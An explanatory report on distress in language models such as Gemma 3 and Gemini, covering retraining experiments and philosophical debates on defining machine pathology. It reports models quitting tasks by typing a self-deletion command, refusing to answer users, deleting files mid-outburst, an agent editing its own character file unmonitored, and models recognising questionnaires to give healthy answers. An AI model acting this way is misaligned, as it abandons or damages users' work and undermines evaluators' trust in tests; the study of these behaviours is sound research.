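Insults such as "Are you stupid?" produced no more distress than neutral rejections, because Gemma began to blame the user instead of itself. Encouragement ("Great effort! You're getting closer!") cut self-deletion on puzzles to about a quarter, but in the conversations that reached the twentieth turn, Gemma was more distressed on average than with neutral rejections. Shah suspects a pressure-cooker effect, in which encouragement holds the distress back until it bursts out. A simpler explanation is that many of the most distressed conversations under neutral rejection had already ended in self-deletion, so the average didn't include them.

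### The part played by post-training

Soligo and colleagues also asked whether the tendency came from pretraining or post-training. Base models don't reliably take turns in a conversation, so the researchers could not test them by rejecting their answers. Instead, they cut short 20 of Gemma's distressed responses and had Claude reword the fragments to remove Gemma's style. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued each fragment 50 times.

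The base models behaved similarly. None averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles, and their averages on other questions ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. Post-training made Gemma express more distress and the other two express less. Some of the fragments the models continued stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared. From these, post-trained Gemma reached high distress in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did.

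The exact rates deserve little weight, because these neutral beginnings came from only ten responses, all of which Gemma had originally continued into distress. It is more informative that post-training increased distress in Gemma but reduced it in OLMo. OLMo's base model reached high distress on non-puzzle questions more often than Gemma's did (14% against 8%), yet the post-trained OLMo was among the calmest models in the study. This fits the persona selection model's account of post-training. Nobody outside Google has been able to examine the stages of Gemma's post-training, so it is unknown which part of it increased distress.

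### Reassurance and retraining

Reassurance only partly reduced Gemma's distress. The researchers told Gemma at the start that it was naturally calm and added remarks such as "Stay positive" to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, its average score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its responses still reached high distress.

They then removed the reassuring words and used the calmest of these responses as training data. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate examples, did not reduce distress when they used 650 calm responses mixed with 500 general ones. A second version, based on a cheerful teacher who enjoys explaining impossible puzzles, slightly increased distress. After this second training, the model's answers to the hostile users averaged 1,074 words, up from 447. Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer answers left more room for emotion. Their scoring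 would have magnified this effect, because the judge rated only the most negative sentence in each response.

Direct preference optimisation worked much better. This method trains the network on pairs of responses to the same conversation, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. After training on 280 pairs, each with a calm response and a frustrated one, Gemma's rate of high distress across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. Its scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall.

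All 280 pairs came from number puzzles with at most three turns, but the improvement extended to eight-turn conversations and to ordinary questions. Only 33 of the frustrated responses scored 5 or more, so the training was mostly against moderate frustration, yet it also removed the breakdowns. Such narrow training should not have had such a broad effect if each level of distress on each subject had a separate basis in the network.

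The training could have taught Gemma only to hide its distress, which would leave the disposition masked. Two findings suggest that it did more. First, training only layers 30 to 35 of the network's 62 worked almost as well as training all of them. Training only from layer 40 onwards did little, though changing the last layers should be enough to censor words. Second, the researchers measured how strongly the middle layers favoured words for emotions such as anger and sadness, and found that they did so much less after training, even when the network was reading the same distressed text. This second measure detects a readiness to write emotional words, so it is not independent of expression.

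The researchers also had the retrained model continue an extremely distressed response from near its end, and 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed. That was lower than for the original Gemma and about the same as for the base model. The retraining seems to have removed the distress that post-training had added, but not the base model's general ability to continue a despairing text.

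Shah instead trained Gemma to answer a conversation full of rejections as calmly as it answers the same question asked on its own. After training on 1,868 examples, self-deletion fell to 0% on puzzles and 1.6% on WildChat requests, so imitating calm responses can work, at least with this choice of examples. The model also refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, up from 49%, although the training examples included no such requests. Shah infers that self-deletion and compliance with harmful requests both arise when pressure pushes the model out of its assistant persona. Alternatively, the training may have taught the model to give less weight to anything around the question. However, the model also became easier to mislead with distracting arguments, which neither explanation clearly predicts.

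### A bug, a feedback loop or a style of apology

Kilpatrick's description of a looping bug fits part of the evidence. The worst responses often end in one phrase or symbol repeated many times, and a fault in the software that serves a model could cause that. But Soligo and colleagues ran Gemma on their own machines, not Google's servers, so in Gemma the cause must lie in the network. A loop also does not explain why the distress begins in coherent sentences several turns earlier, or why it depends on the user saying "wrong". Gemini's network is not public, so its episodes could have involved a software fault as well. A disposition can also be a "bug" in the looser sense of something the developer did not want.

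A different kind of loop could arise within the conversation, as Gemma continues its own despairing text. To test this, Soligo and colleagues kept the rejections but replaced Gemma's earlier answers with a note that they had been omitted. By the fifth turn, about 14% of responses to puzzles were highly distressed, compared with roughly 80% when the model could see what it had written. Seeing its own words evidently makes Gemma much more distressed, though removing them also removed the record of its failed attempts.

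Shah's experiment shows that the loop can restart. He took conversations in which Gemma was already distressed, rewrote all its earlier replies to be calm, and continued the rejections. Its distress score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. If the earlier despair had been the only cause, Gemma should have stayed calm. More likely, rejection produces the first signs of distress and the model's own text then amplifies them.

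Every model in the study received its own earlier replies as input in the same way, and most stayed calm. So the loop alone cannot explain why Gemma spirals and OLMo does not. The difference comes from how readily each network produces a first despairing sentence and how strongly it responds to those already in the conversation. In the terms of Ward and colleagues, Gemma's distress is a reflective trait.

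The remaining possibility is that Gemma learned an extravagant style of apology, which a judge of emotional language mistakes for distress. This explanation has some merit, particularly for Gemini, whose most distressed responses favour words such as "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". But a response can be very apologetic without being distressed. Some of the calm responses used to retrain Gemma were full of apologies, including "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", which scored 0. Training towards such responses stopped the breakdowns and did not require removing the apologies.

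The behaviour also goes beyond wording. Gemma typed the self-deletion command in up to half of its conversations, and Gemini deleted files in the June episode. Gemini Flash told one user that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". An apologetic style alone would not make a model stop working, although a model playing a despairing character might stop to stay in role. These results cannot show whether the models feel anything, and Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the responses reflect internal states, role-play or patterns learned from text.

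### A disposition of particular networks

Gemma 3's distress has a known trigger, occurs at a high rate when scored by different judges, and appears with puzzles, factual questions and everyday requests. It also distinguishes Gemma from most other models and became stronger during post-training. On this evidence it is a disposition, and the evidence is much stronger than a single outburst in a hundred conversations would be. The case for Gemini is weaker because researchers could test only its behaviour, but its public episodes occurred in ordinary use, where the model had little reason to suspect a test. Gemma sometimes did suspect a test, and told Shah's simulated user that it was being probed for its reaction to negativity.

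A small Microsoft model, Phi-4-multimodal, also produced distressed responses. In an earlier trial with a different judge, Soligo and colleagues answered every attempt with the single word "Incorrect." By the fifth turn, 34% of Gemma 27B's responses were highly distressed, as were 20% of those from Phi-4-multimodal, whose text soon became garbled. Nothing similar appeared in informal trials of many other models.

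It is less clear whether the disposition is broad enough to be a personality trait. Soligo and colleagues used another model to try to provoke anger, fear, depression and frustration in Gemma and several other open models, through open-ended conversations involving threats, dismissals and shifting demands. Gemma scored highest on every emotion except anger. Human neuroticism includes anger, so Gemma's pattern matches it only partly, though the anger result could be due to chance because there were only about ten conversations for each emotion. Still, Gemma shows distress under threats as well as after failed puzzles, so the disposition is broader than a habit of responding to the word "wrong".

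Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejections with Gemma 4 and found that its frustration rose over the conversation but stayed far below Gemma 3's, though slightly above that of other models. Gemma 4 never deleted itself. When they rewrote its first six replies to be frustrated, its next replies were much calmer, whereas Gemma 3 continued in the same tone. Along the Assistant axis, Gemma 4's activations also stayed closer than Gemma 3's to those of a neutral coding conversation. Dhoot and Shah do not know what Google changed between the two models.

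Their results for Gemma 4 fit the idea of a learned style better than Gemma 3's do. Its visible replies became more frustrated while its private reasoning stayed detached and analytical, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4.6 frustration rose in both. The margins of error were wide, and Gemma 3 produces no private reasoning to compare. If the pattern holds, a user who saw only the replies could take Gemma 4's remaining frustration for a milder form of Gemma 3's, although the two might have different causes.

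## Whether pathology can be defined without a baseline of normal variation

Gemma 3's distress under repeated rejection was unusual among the nine models that Soligo and colleagues tested, but unusual behaviour is not always pathological. Calling the distress a disorder requires a baseline, a standard for judging whether behaviour is unusual or faulty. Philosophers and psychiatrists have offered several accounts of what makes a human condition a disorder, which require different kinds of baseline.

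### Rarity and typical function

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) shows that a disorder cannot be defined simply as a rare condition. Red hair is rare but healthy, while hardening of the arteries is nearly universal and still a disease. Medicine does not consistently define abnormality by rarity either. The normal range for height comes from how heights vary in the population, but the upper limit for blood pressure may mark the point above which people fall ill or die more often.

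A need for treatment is no better as a test of pathology. Doctors perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe contraceptives for patients they don't consider diseased, and they recognise many diseases they cannot treat. Developers likewise retrain models for many reasons. Google's promise to fix Gemini's self-reproach shows that the company disliked the behaviour, not that the behaviour is a disorder.

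Boorse's own account combines rarity with function. A body part's function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some function well below its typical efficiency. Red hair is rare but is not a disease, because it impairs no function. The baseline comes from a reference class, such as people of one sex and similar age, so being unable to walk is a disorder in an adult but not in a baby. The account therefore needs a population to establish both what a part normally does and how well. It also needs an exception for injuries that the environment inflicts on everyone, since otherwise no universal condition could be a disease.

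*The Concept of Mental Dysfunction* (Annett, 2023) quotes a passage in which Boorse accepts that how far below average a function must fall to count as pathological is a matter of convention. He thinks this seldom matters in practice, because most diseases involve deficits that are large by any reasonable standard.

The choice of reference class is harder to dismiss. A heavy smoker's lungs are typical of heavy smokers, so grouping people by age and sex but not by smoking needs a justification. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend his claim that facts alone determine who is healthy. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, replies that her arguments do not undermine theories like Boorse's. Hausman (2014) thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth, but specifies that the comparison should be made in a benchmark environment as well as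 within a reference class.

However the dispute about people is resolved, biology supplies species, sexes and ages as comparison groups. Researchers could group language models by size, company, release date or whether they reason before answering, but none of these groupings is an obvious counterpart of a species. Models also have no clear equivalent of survival and reproduction by which to determine what their parts are for. A benchmark environment is easier to provide, because a tester can give every model the same system prompt and settings, though a prompt that suits a coding tool may be a poor benchmark for a companion app.

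### Failed functions and harm

Jerome Wakefield's 1992 "harmful dysfunction" analysis does not depend on what is typical. On his account, a condition is a disorder if a mechanism inside a person fails to perform its natural function and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. A natural function is an effect that helps explain why the mechanism exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

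Wakefield took this idea of function from the philosopher Larry Wright, whose 1973 analysis Annett describes. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Natural selection explains why organs are there, and a designer's intention explains why artefacts such as car parts are there.

Part of the case for this account is that an alternative performs badly. The 1987 revision of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) counted distress or disability as a sign of dysfunction only if it was not an expectable response to events. Wakefield pointed out that extreme laziness or cowardice would then qualify as a disorder, because it is harmful and statistically unusual, while a broken arm would not, because an arm can be expected to break under enough pressure.

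Wakefield (2014) agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires some part of the organism to fail at its biological function, and that whether it has failed is a matter of fact. But Wakefield objects that Boorse's arbitrary cut-off would let psychiatrists label social deviance as illness. Boorse (2024) rejects the requirement that a disorder be harmful, citing five harmless skin disorders and diseases such as emphysema that begin before a patient has any symptoms.

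Wakefield's account does not require comparing a person with others. A heart that does not pump has failed, however other hearts perform. But the account does require knowing what a mechanism is for, which is difficult to establish for minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) reports the criticism that the account relies on unproven assumptions about natural selection. Some disorders may also come from a mismatch between a person's traits and their surroundings, with no broken mechanism. And since mechanisms can work more or less well, even Wakefield has to decide how poorly one must perform before it has failed, and comparison with other people would be a natural way to decide.

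The function of a language model's behaviour can be traced to two histories, what its developers intended and what its training rewarded, and these can conflict. Suppose a developer wants honest answers but human raters prefer flattering ones. The model then learns to flatter because flattery pleased the raters, so flattery performs its function according to the training history but is a failure according to the developer's intention. Wright's formula covers both histories and gives neither priority. Gemma's case is even less clear, because nobody outside Google knows which part of its post-training increased its distress. The distress could be a failed mechanism, a habit that training rewarded or a side effect of something else.

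Harm also works differently for models, because Wakefield means harm to the person who has the disorder. When a model deletes files during an outburst, it harms the user. Whether anything could harm the model itself is unsettled.

### Cultural expectations and extreme traits

The DSM-5 (2013) describes a personality disorder as a lasting pattern of experience and behaviour that deviates markedly from the expectations of the person's culture. The pattern must also be inflexible, appear across many situations, and cause significant distress or impairment. The baseline in this definition is what the culture expects, which can differ from what most people do. For example, a culture may expect honesty even if most of its members lie.

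Applying this to a model requires deciding whose expectations count. Users of a coding tool expect short technical answers, while users of a companion app may welcome talk about feelings. These expectations also change quickly. A chatbot that answered a yes-or-no question with three cheerful paragraphs might have seemed ordinary one year and tiresome the next.

The manual's general definition of mental disorder excludes socially deviant behaviour, and conflicts between an individual and society, unless they result from a dysfunction in the individual. A model that merely offends its users would therefore not qualify. To decide whether it has a dysfunction, we would again have to ask what its mechanisms are for.

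On the dimensional view, a personality disorder is an extreme of a normal trait, together with impairment. There is no gap between healthy and disordered personalities, just as there is none between short and tall people. The World Health Organization's current classification, the ICD-11, takes this approach and grades personality disorder by severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dimensional approaches highlight the "boundary problem" of where normal variation ends, although classifications with separate categories have unclear edges too.

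This view depends heavily on a population, because we have to establish which traits people differ on and how their scores are spread. Neither is settled for models. The Big Five suit them poorly, and the six factors that Zhao and colleagues drew from agents' records mostly describe style, so a model could write "we" and "please" more than any other model without anything being wrong with it.

Impairment is easier to establish than extremity, because a tester can measure it in one model without comparing that model to others. With the imagined coding assistant, a tester could stop many copies of one conversation just after the first sentence of self-reproach, delete that sentence from half of them, and let them all continue. If the copies that kept the sentence fixed the code less often, the self-reproach would be impairing the work. The test would not show that the self-reproach is pathological,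 though, because many ordinary habits also impair work.

### Outliers among nine models

Boorse's account, the dimensional view and simple rarity all need a population, and studies of models often have a very small one. Researchers commonly express how unusual a score is as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the score and the average:

z = (x − x̄) / s

The z-score is z = (x − x̄)/s, where x is the individual's score, x̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. A tester might call a model abnormal if its z-score exceeds 3. In a group of nine models, no model's z-score can exceed 3, however extreme its score is.

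The reason is that an outlier also increases the standard deviation. Suppose it lies a distance d above the average of n models. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so those of the other n − 1 models must add up to −d. Their squares are smallest when the deviations are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each. The sum of all the squares is therefore at least

d² + d²/(n − 1) = d²n/(n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 gives the variance, so s² is at least d²n/(n − 1)², and

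z = d/s ≤ (n − 1)/√n

For nine models the limit is 8/3, or 2.67. A z-score above 3 requires at least 11 models.

Suppose eight models become distressed in 1% of conversations and a ninth in 70%. The average is 8.7%, the standard deviation is 23 percentage points, and the ninth model has a z-score of 2.67. If the ninth model's rate were 5% instead, the average would be 1.4% and the standard deviation 1.3 points, and its z-score would still be 2.67. A model that becomes distressed in most conversations can therefore have the same z-score as one that does so in one of twenty. With two models at 70% and seven at 1%, the two extreme models each have a z-score of only 1.76, because each raises the average and standard deviation used to score the other.

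A tester can avoid the limit by comparing each model with the average and spread of the others, or by reporting only the rates. Neither method makes the reference class larger. In medicine, a normal range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, leaving 2.5% at each end. With the 80 models that Zhao and colleagues studied, each end would contain two models. Models from the same company are also not independent examples, and four of the nine models in the Gemma study came from Google.

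### An attempt to describe normal models

In *Model Medicine* (2026), Jihoon Jeong, who trained as a physician, proposes a clinical science of AI models, with scans, syndromes and treatments. He is unusually frank about the missing baseline. In his simulation Agora-12, AI agents traded and formed alliances to survive. Agents running on Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time when their instructions cast them as citizens and 15% of the time when cast as merchants. Jeong first recorded this sensitivity as a disorder but later changed his mind.

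Jeong reclassified Mistral's sensitivity as a trait that could become a problem in some conditions, by analogy with a treadmill test. If a patient's heartbeat becomes irregular only under maximal exertion, a cardiologist does not diagnose heart disease from that alone, and Agora-12 was also a stress test. He concedes that the simulation compared models with one another but "never defined what 'normal' looks like". The correction is sensible but incomplete, because *Model Medicine* still presents Mistral as the index case, or defining example, of the syndrome.

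Jeong met the same difficulty when he compared activity inside three models of similar size, from different companies, as they processed the same prompts. Activity in Google's Gemma-2-2B was spread evenly across the layers, while in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B it was concentrated in the first two. Llama looks pathologically concentrated if Gemma is the standard, and Gemma looks wasteful if Llama is. Jeong calls this "baseline bias". His own first case is an example of it, because he had already chosen Gemma as his healthy model after scanning it with a single prompt, "The capital of France is".

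To supply the missing norms, Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, presents a Model Temperament Index and tries it on ten small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The index gives each model four scores:

- **Reactivity** is how much its answers change when the wording or setting changes but the task does not.
- **Compliance** is how often it gives up its stated opinion during five rounds of pressure from a user.
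- **Sociality** is how much attention it gives to the relationship with the user without being asked.
- **Resilience** is how well the quality of its answers holds up under overload, contradictions and false premises.

The scores are based mainly on the models' behaviour, which avoids many of the problems of questionnaires. Every model runs with its default system prompt and at a temperature of 0, which is in effect the kind of benchmark environment that Hausman describes. Because a temperature of 0 removes random token choice, the index would miss a breakdown that happens in one run out of a hundred.

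Ten models are too few to establish a normal range. On compliance, one model gave way every time and four never did, so a range that included all ten would cover the whole scale. Jeong also took the cut-offs for labels such as "solitary" and "connected" from the same ten models, and acknowledges that this is circular. Moving the cut-offs by 0.05 would change the labels of two or three models. At least three of the published labels do not follow the stated cut-offs. For example, Mistral is labelled "solitary", but its sociality score of 0.18 is in the range for "mixed".

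Jeong reports that the four scores are largely independent, because no correlation among the nine post-trained models exceeds 0.42. With only nine models, though, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval of about −0.35 to 0.84, so the scores could still be strongly related.

Whether one version of DeepSeek-R1 is an outlier on resilience depends on whether the reference class includes the tenth model, which is a base model. The base model scored lowest, at 0.54, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 0.75, while the other eight scored between 0.92 and 0.97. With all ten models included, DeepSeek-R1 is exactly one standard deviation below average, which is unremarkable. Without the base model, it is 2.6 standard deviations below average, close to the maximum possible in a sample of nine. Jeong has a reason to exclude the base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant. But DeepSeek-R1 is the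 only model in the sample trained specifically to reason before answering, so one could exclude it on similar grounds, leaving no outlier.

### Comparing a model with itself

If models differ too much to be judged against one another, each could instead be compared with its own earlier version. Jeong did this by disturbing parts of a network and checking whether its prediction changed. The base version of Gemma-2-2B continued "The capital of France is" with "a", and none of 30 disturbances changed this. After post-training, the model answered "Paris", but 8 of 24 disturbances changed its answer. Jeong describes this as damage done by the treatment, but a user who wanted to know the capital of France would consider the new answer an improvement.

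Comparing a model with its base model shows what post-training changed, without reference to any other model. Deciding which version is healthier requires a further standard, such as accuracy or robustness, and here accuracy and robustness conflict. Base models are a particularly awkward standard because they have no default character and because almost everything that makes an assistant useful is a deviation from its base model.

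Slow change in a deployed system raises the same question. Jeong describes an AI agent that could edit the file describing its own character. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes. Among other things, it deleted the phrase "eager to please". Reviewing the edits, the agent wrote that it did not know whether they were growth or drift. A record of the changes does not show which it was either, because a system departs from its earlier self whether it is improving or deteriorating.

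Jeong provisionally names this condition "Shell Drift Syndrome". One of its four necessary criteria is that the system's operators are not monitoring the changes. By this definition, the agent would no longer have the syndrome if its owner began to read the file, even if the agent kept making the same edits. The definition therefore does not describe a disorder of the agent, though it may be a good rule for deciding when to worry.

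A model's usual behaviour is another possible baseline, but it is better for identifying abnormal episodes than abnormal lasting traits. The coding assistant's outburst stands out against its 99 calm conversations. But a model that had insulted every user since its release would count as healthy by this standard, because insulting users would be its usual behaviour.

*Model Medicine* contains two lists of conditions for a trait to become a disorder, and they disagree about whether a baseline is needed. Both require impairment and a pattern that appears in more than one context. The first also requires that the model cannot correct itself once the stress is removed, and that the pattern deviates from the model's own baseline. The second, which follows the DSM-5 criteria for personality disorder, instead requires inflexibility and harm. A model that has always insulted everyone could meet the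 second list in full, but it fails the first because insulting people is its baseline. A person whose personality disorder began in adolescence is in a similar position, and psychiatrists do not require such a patient to have been different before.

Users often judge models by human standards, as when they describe a chatbot as neurotic. Psychologists have measured human norms on thousands of people, but these norms describe how people respond in human circumstances, which rarely include answering the same question a thousand times with no memory of previous attempts. A human cut-off on a psychiatric scale can show that a model's answers resemble those of patients, but not that they are unusual for a model. Comparison with people makes more sense where a model does a person's job. If a human programmer would be at fault for deleting a client's files in a fit of despair, a company has reason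 to object when its coding agent does the same.

### Intended operation

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) avoids the need for a population by defining pathology relative to what a system is supposed to do. A "synthetic pathology" is a persistent and maladaptive pattern of deviation from normative or intended operation that significantly impairs the system's function, reliability or alignment. Isolated errors and simple bugs do not qualify. The definition still presupposes a baseline of "normative machine coherence", in which the system reliably keeps to its intended parameters, goals and ethical constraints.

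From this starting point, they describe 32 dysfunctions in seven groups, ranging from invented facts to the rejection of human values. Each has a clinical name, such as "Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome" for a model so moralistic that it stops being useful. They stress that the names are analogies, not claims about suffering or consciousness. An advantage of this approach is that a tester could find a fault in a model even if no other model existed. Facebook's translation system once turned "good morning" into "attack them", and people could call that a mistake without surveying other translation systems.

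In a pilot study, 12 people read 20 descriptions of real incidents and chose a diagnosis for each from three options. On average, they picked the most popular diagnosis 83.8% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 48%, rather than 33%, because the most popular answer is identified only after the votes are counted. The participants were therefore responding to real differences between the descriptions. However, every option was a disorder, so the study could not test whether people agree that anything pathological had happened.

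Several of the incidents do not fit the definition. In one, a fault in the software that stored data for ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In another, faulty trading code cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both look like the bugs that the definition excludes, and Knight Capital's program was not a language model. The framework needs a way to separate patterns in a network's behaviour from faults in the software around it, and its definition does not provide one.

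"Intended" is also an imprecise term. In 2024 Google's image generator responded to requests for Vikings with pictures of Black and Asian warriors, which Watson and Hessami attribute to an aggressive attempt to enforce diversity. The system did what Google asked if the request was simply for diversity, but it failed if Google wanted diversity only where it was historically plausible. Google admitted that it had "missed the mark", but a developer's later regret can't substitute for a specification that people could have checked in advance.

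### Guessing as a test

Language models often give confident but false answers when they lack the relevant information. Researchers call this hallucination or confabulation, and *Psychopathia Machinalis* lists it among its 32 dysfunctions. It is a useful test case for theories of disorder because it is common, measurable and apparently harmful.

One way to measure it is to take the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculate its guessing rate, the share on which it guesses instead of responding that it does not know.

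There may be no typical rate to serve as a baseline. Suppose four models have guessing rates of 5%, 10%, 50% and 60%. Their average is 31%, but the nearest model is 19 points away from it, and no model is much more than one standard deviation from it. If the sample included only the two highest, the average would be 55%, and a new model with a guessing rate of 5% would look abnormal. What counts as normal would therefore depend on which models were in the sample.

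The model with the lowest guessing rate is not always the best, either. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything has a rate of 0% and is useless. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, while model B answers 30% correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest. A's guessing rate is six times B's, but A gives false answers to slightly fewer questions overall, 6% (0.60 × 10%) compared with 7% (0.10 × 70%).

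Whether a particular guess is a mistake depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing correctly. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing earns p points on average and a blank earns none, so it always pays to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above 50%. A model whose training resembled the first test would learn to guess freely. On Wakefield's account, with training in the place of natural selection, the guessing would then be no dysfunction, since the mechanism would be doing exactly what it was selected to do. The result could still be terrible for someone asking about a drug dose.

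Boorse's theory is based on typical function, so it struggles to explain why a normal flaw, one that every model shares, can still be bad. If every model guesses at least some of the time, guessing is like hardening of the arteries, which nearly everyone has. Boorse makes an exception for injuries that the environment inflicts on everyone, and perhaps it could apply here if all the companies trained their models on tests that reward guessing. But a model has no constitution apart from its training, so there is no clear line between an injury from the environment and the way the model is made.

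A specification is a better standard than a baseline of normal variation, because a tester can use it to identify a fault without comparing the model to others. Suppose a developer states that a model should answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right. A tester could ask the model thousands of questions, estimate how likely it was to be right on each, and count how often it broke the rule. Breaking the rule would be a fault even if every other model did the same, and a rare but harmless habit would not be a fault unless the specification forbade it.

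A drawback of this definition is that pathology depends on what the developer wanted. A company that makes a tool for inventing product names might set the threshold for guessing at 5%, because a bad suggestion does no harm. The same network, guessing just as often, would be faulty in one product and healthy in the other. A developer could also remove a pathology by deleting a sentence from the specification, without changing the network. An app designed to keep lonely people talking by flattering them would count as healthy if it flattered them well.

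Watson and Hessami might answer that their baseline includes ethical constraints as well as goals. If these are only the constraints that the developer intended, the flattering app still passes. If they are constraints that any system ought to respect, the app fails, but that judgement rests on ethics rather than intended operation, and people would first have to agree on the ethics. Wakefield's requirement of harm has a similar effect, because it takes the standard of harm from the surrounding culture rather than the designer. A behaviour that both breaks a specification and harms users is faulty by either standard, and nobody needs to know how models normally vary to judge it. Behaviour that is faulty by only one standard is harder to classify. For example, a companion app instructed to talk openly about feelings may upset users with expressions of despair that the company asked for.

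## What clinical tests and induced disorders show

Some language models score as high on psychiatric questionnaires as people with severe anxiety. Researchers have also deliberately produced models that answer as if they were depressed or paranoid. A questionnaire score suggests a disorder only relative to a cut-off, and the existing cut-offs are all based on people's scores.

### How a questionnaire gets its cut-off

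The PHQ-9, a common screening questionnaire for depression, has nine items about the past two weeks. Patients rate each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as a sign of possible depression.

That number comes from comparing people's scores with separate diagnoses. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* describes an analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 people that used semi-structured interviews as the standard. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, liken such an interview to a guided conversation, in which the interviewer can add questions and uses clinical judgement to decide whether symptoms are present. The analysis compared cut-offs by sensitivity (the share of depressed people who reach the cut-off) and specificity (the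 share of other people who stay below it), and both were 0.85 at a cut-off of 10.

One way to choose a cut-off is to find the score with the highest Youden's index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one no better than chance. The best cut-off varies between groups. In Spanish primary care, *Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder in adult patients* found a J of 0.62 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.66 at 14. *Validation of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for Major Depressive Disorder* found that 10 worked best for Dutch employees on sick leave, but cites studies in which the best cut-off was 6 for Dutch primary care patients and 12 for people with diabetes. Physical illness may explain some of the variation, because it can cause the same symptoms as depression.

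Even in people, reaching the cut-off is not a diagnosis. If 10% of a clinic's patients are depressed, 8.5% of all patients will be depressed and reach the cut-off (0.85 × 10%), and 13.5% will reach it without being depressed (0.15 × 90%). Fewer than four in ten patients who reach the cut-off will have depression.

No one can do this calculation for language models, because there is no separate diagnosis to compare their scores with. The items also fit models badly. Four of the nine concern sleep, tiredness, appetite, and slowed or restless movement. A model that truthfully denied all four could score at most 15, so it would need two thirds of the remaining points to reach 10. A doctor can also ask whether a patient's low mood is new or began with a bereavement, but a model has no life history and usually no record of the past two weeks. Models may also refuse to answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric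 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which major models refused about 30% of the time on standard human scales.

A threshold designed for people is easier to apply to models if it checks for consistency rather than illness. The MMPI, a long questionnaire for psychiatric assessment, contains pairs of items with similar or opposite meanings, and is scored for how often a person's answers to a pair conflict. A score above 80 on this check traditionally invalidates a person's results. *MindShift* (2025) found that the other scales were untrustworthy for models above this threshold but internally consistent for those below it. When prompts gave large models a psychological bias, their scores moved in the expected direction 95 to 100% of the time. The paper concludes that the MMPI is a valid measure of personality traits in language models, but these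 results mainly show that it can detect a character described in a prompt.

### Language models as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, a University of Luxembourg study that first appeared in December 2025, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini play psychotherapy clients. A researcher acting as a supportive therapist first asked each model open questions about its past, relationships and fears. The model then stayed in the role of client and completed more than 20 questionnaires on anxiety, depression, shame and other subjects. Claude declined to take part as a client.

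Gemini described its training as a childhood with strict parents and its safety testing as a betrayal, although no prompt mentioned trauma. Grok and ChatGPT gave milder accounts of conflict between being helpful and obeying restrictions.

The questionnaire scores depended heavily on whether the researchers presented items one at a time or all at once. The first score in each pair in this table is the one-at-a-time result.

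| Version | Anxiety (0–21) | Worry (16–80) | Trauma-related shame (0–72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12, then 0 | 80, then 16 | 3, then 1 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7, then 0 | 27, then 16 | 47, then 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15, then 19 | 76, then 80 | 72, then 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7, then 16 | 49, then 76 | 1, then 49 |

On the GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire, a score of 10 to 14 counts as moderate anxiety in people and 15 or more as severe. ChatGPT's scores fell from moderate anxiety and the maximum possible worry to the lowest possible on both when it was given all the items together. Khadangi and colleagues observe that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers. Gemini Fast, however, appeared much more disturbed when it was given the complete questionnaire.

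Some of the scores are hard to interpret as symptoms. Gemini Pro, which has no body, scored 43 out of 54 for health anxiety when it saw the whole questionnaire, but only 9 when it saw one item at a time. Grok 4 Expert scored 150 out of 150 for mystical experience in one format and 0 in the other. All three model families also scored comparatively low on neuroticism in a Big Five questionnaire. In people, constant worry is a large part of neuroticism, so a respondent who reports maximum worry but low neuroticism is giving contradictory answers.

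### The effect of the therapist

One objection is that a model that continues a conversation plausibly will supply a troubled past when someone treats it as a client, because patients are expected to tell their story in therapy. Khadangi and colleagues tested this in 525 further sessions, added in a July 2026 revision.

In one experiment, researchers varied the interviewer's manner over 100 sessions and ended each with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, given one item at a time. With a warm interviewer, 80% of sessions produced scores in the moderate or severe range, and the average score was 13.1. With an interviewer who used cognitive therapy techniques, the figures were 96% and 14.0. No session reached even the mild range when the interviewer was neutral (average 0.04) or declined to discuss feelings (average 0).

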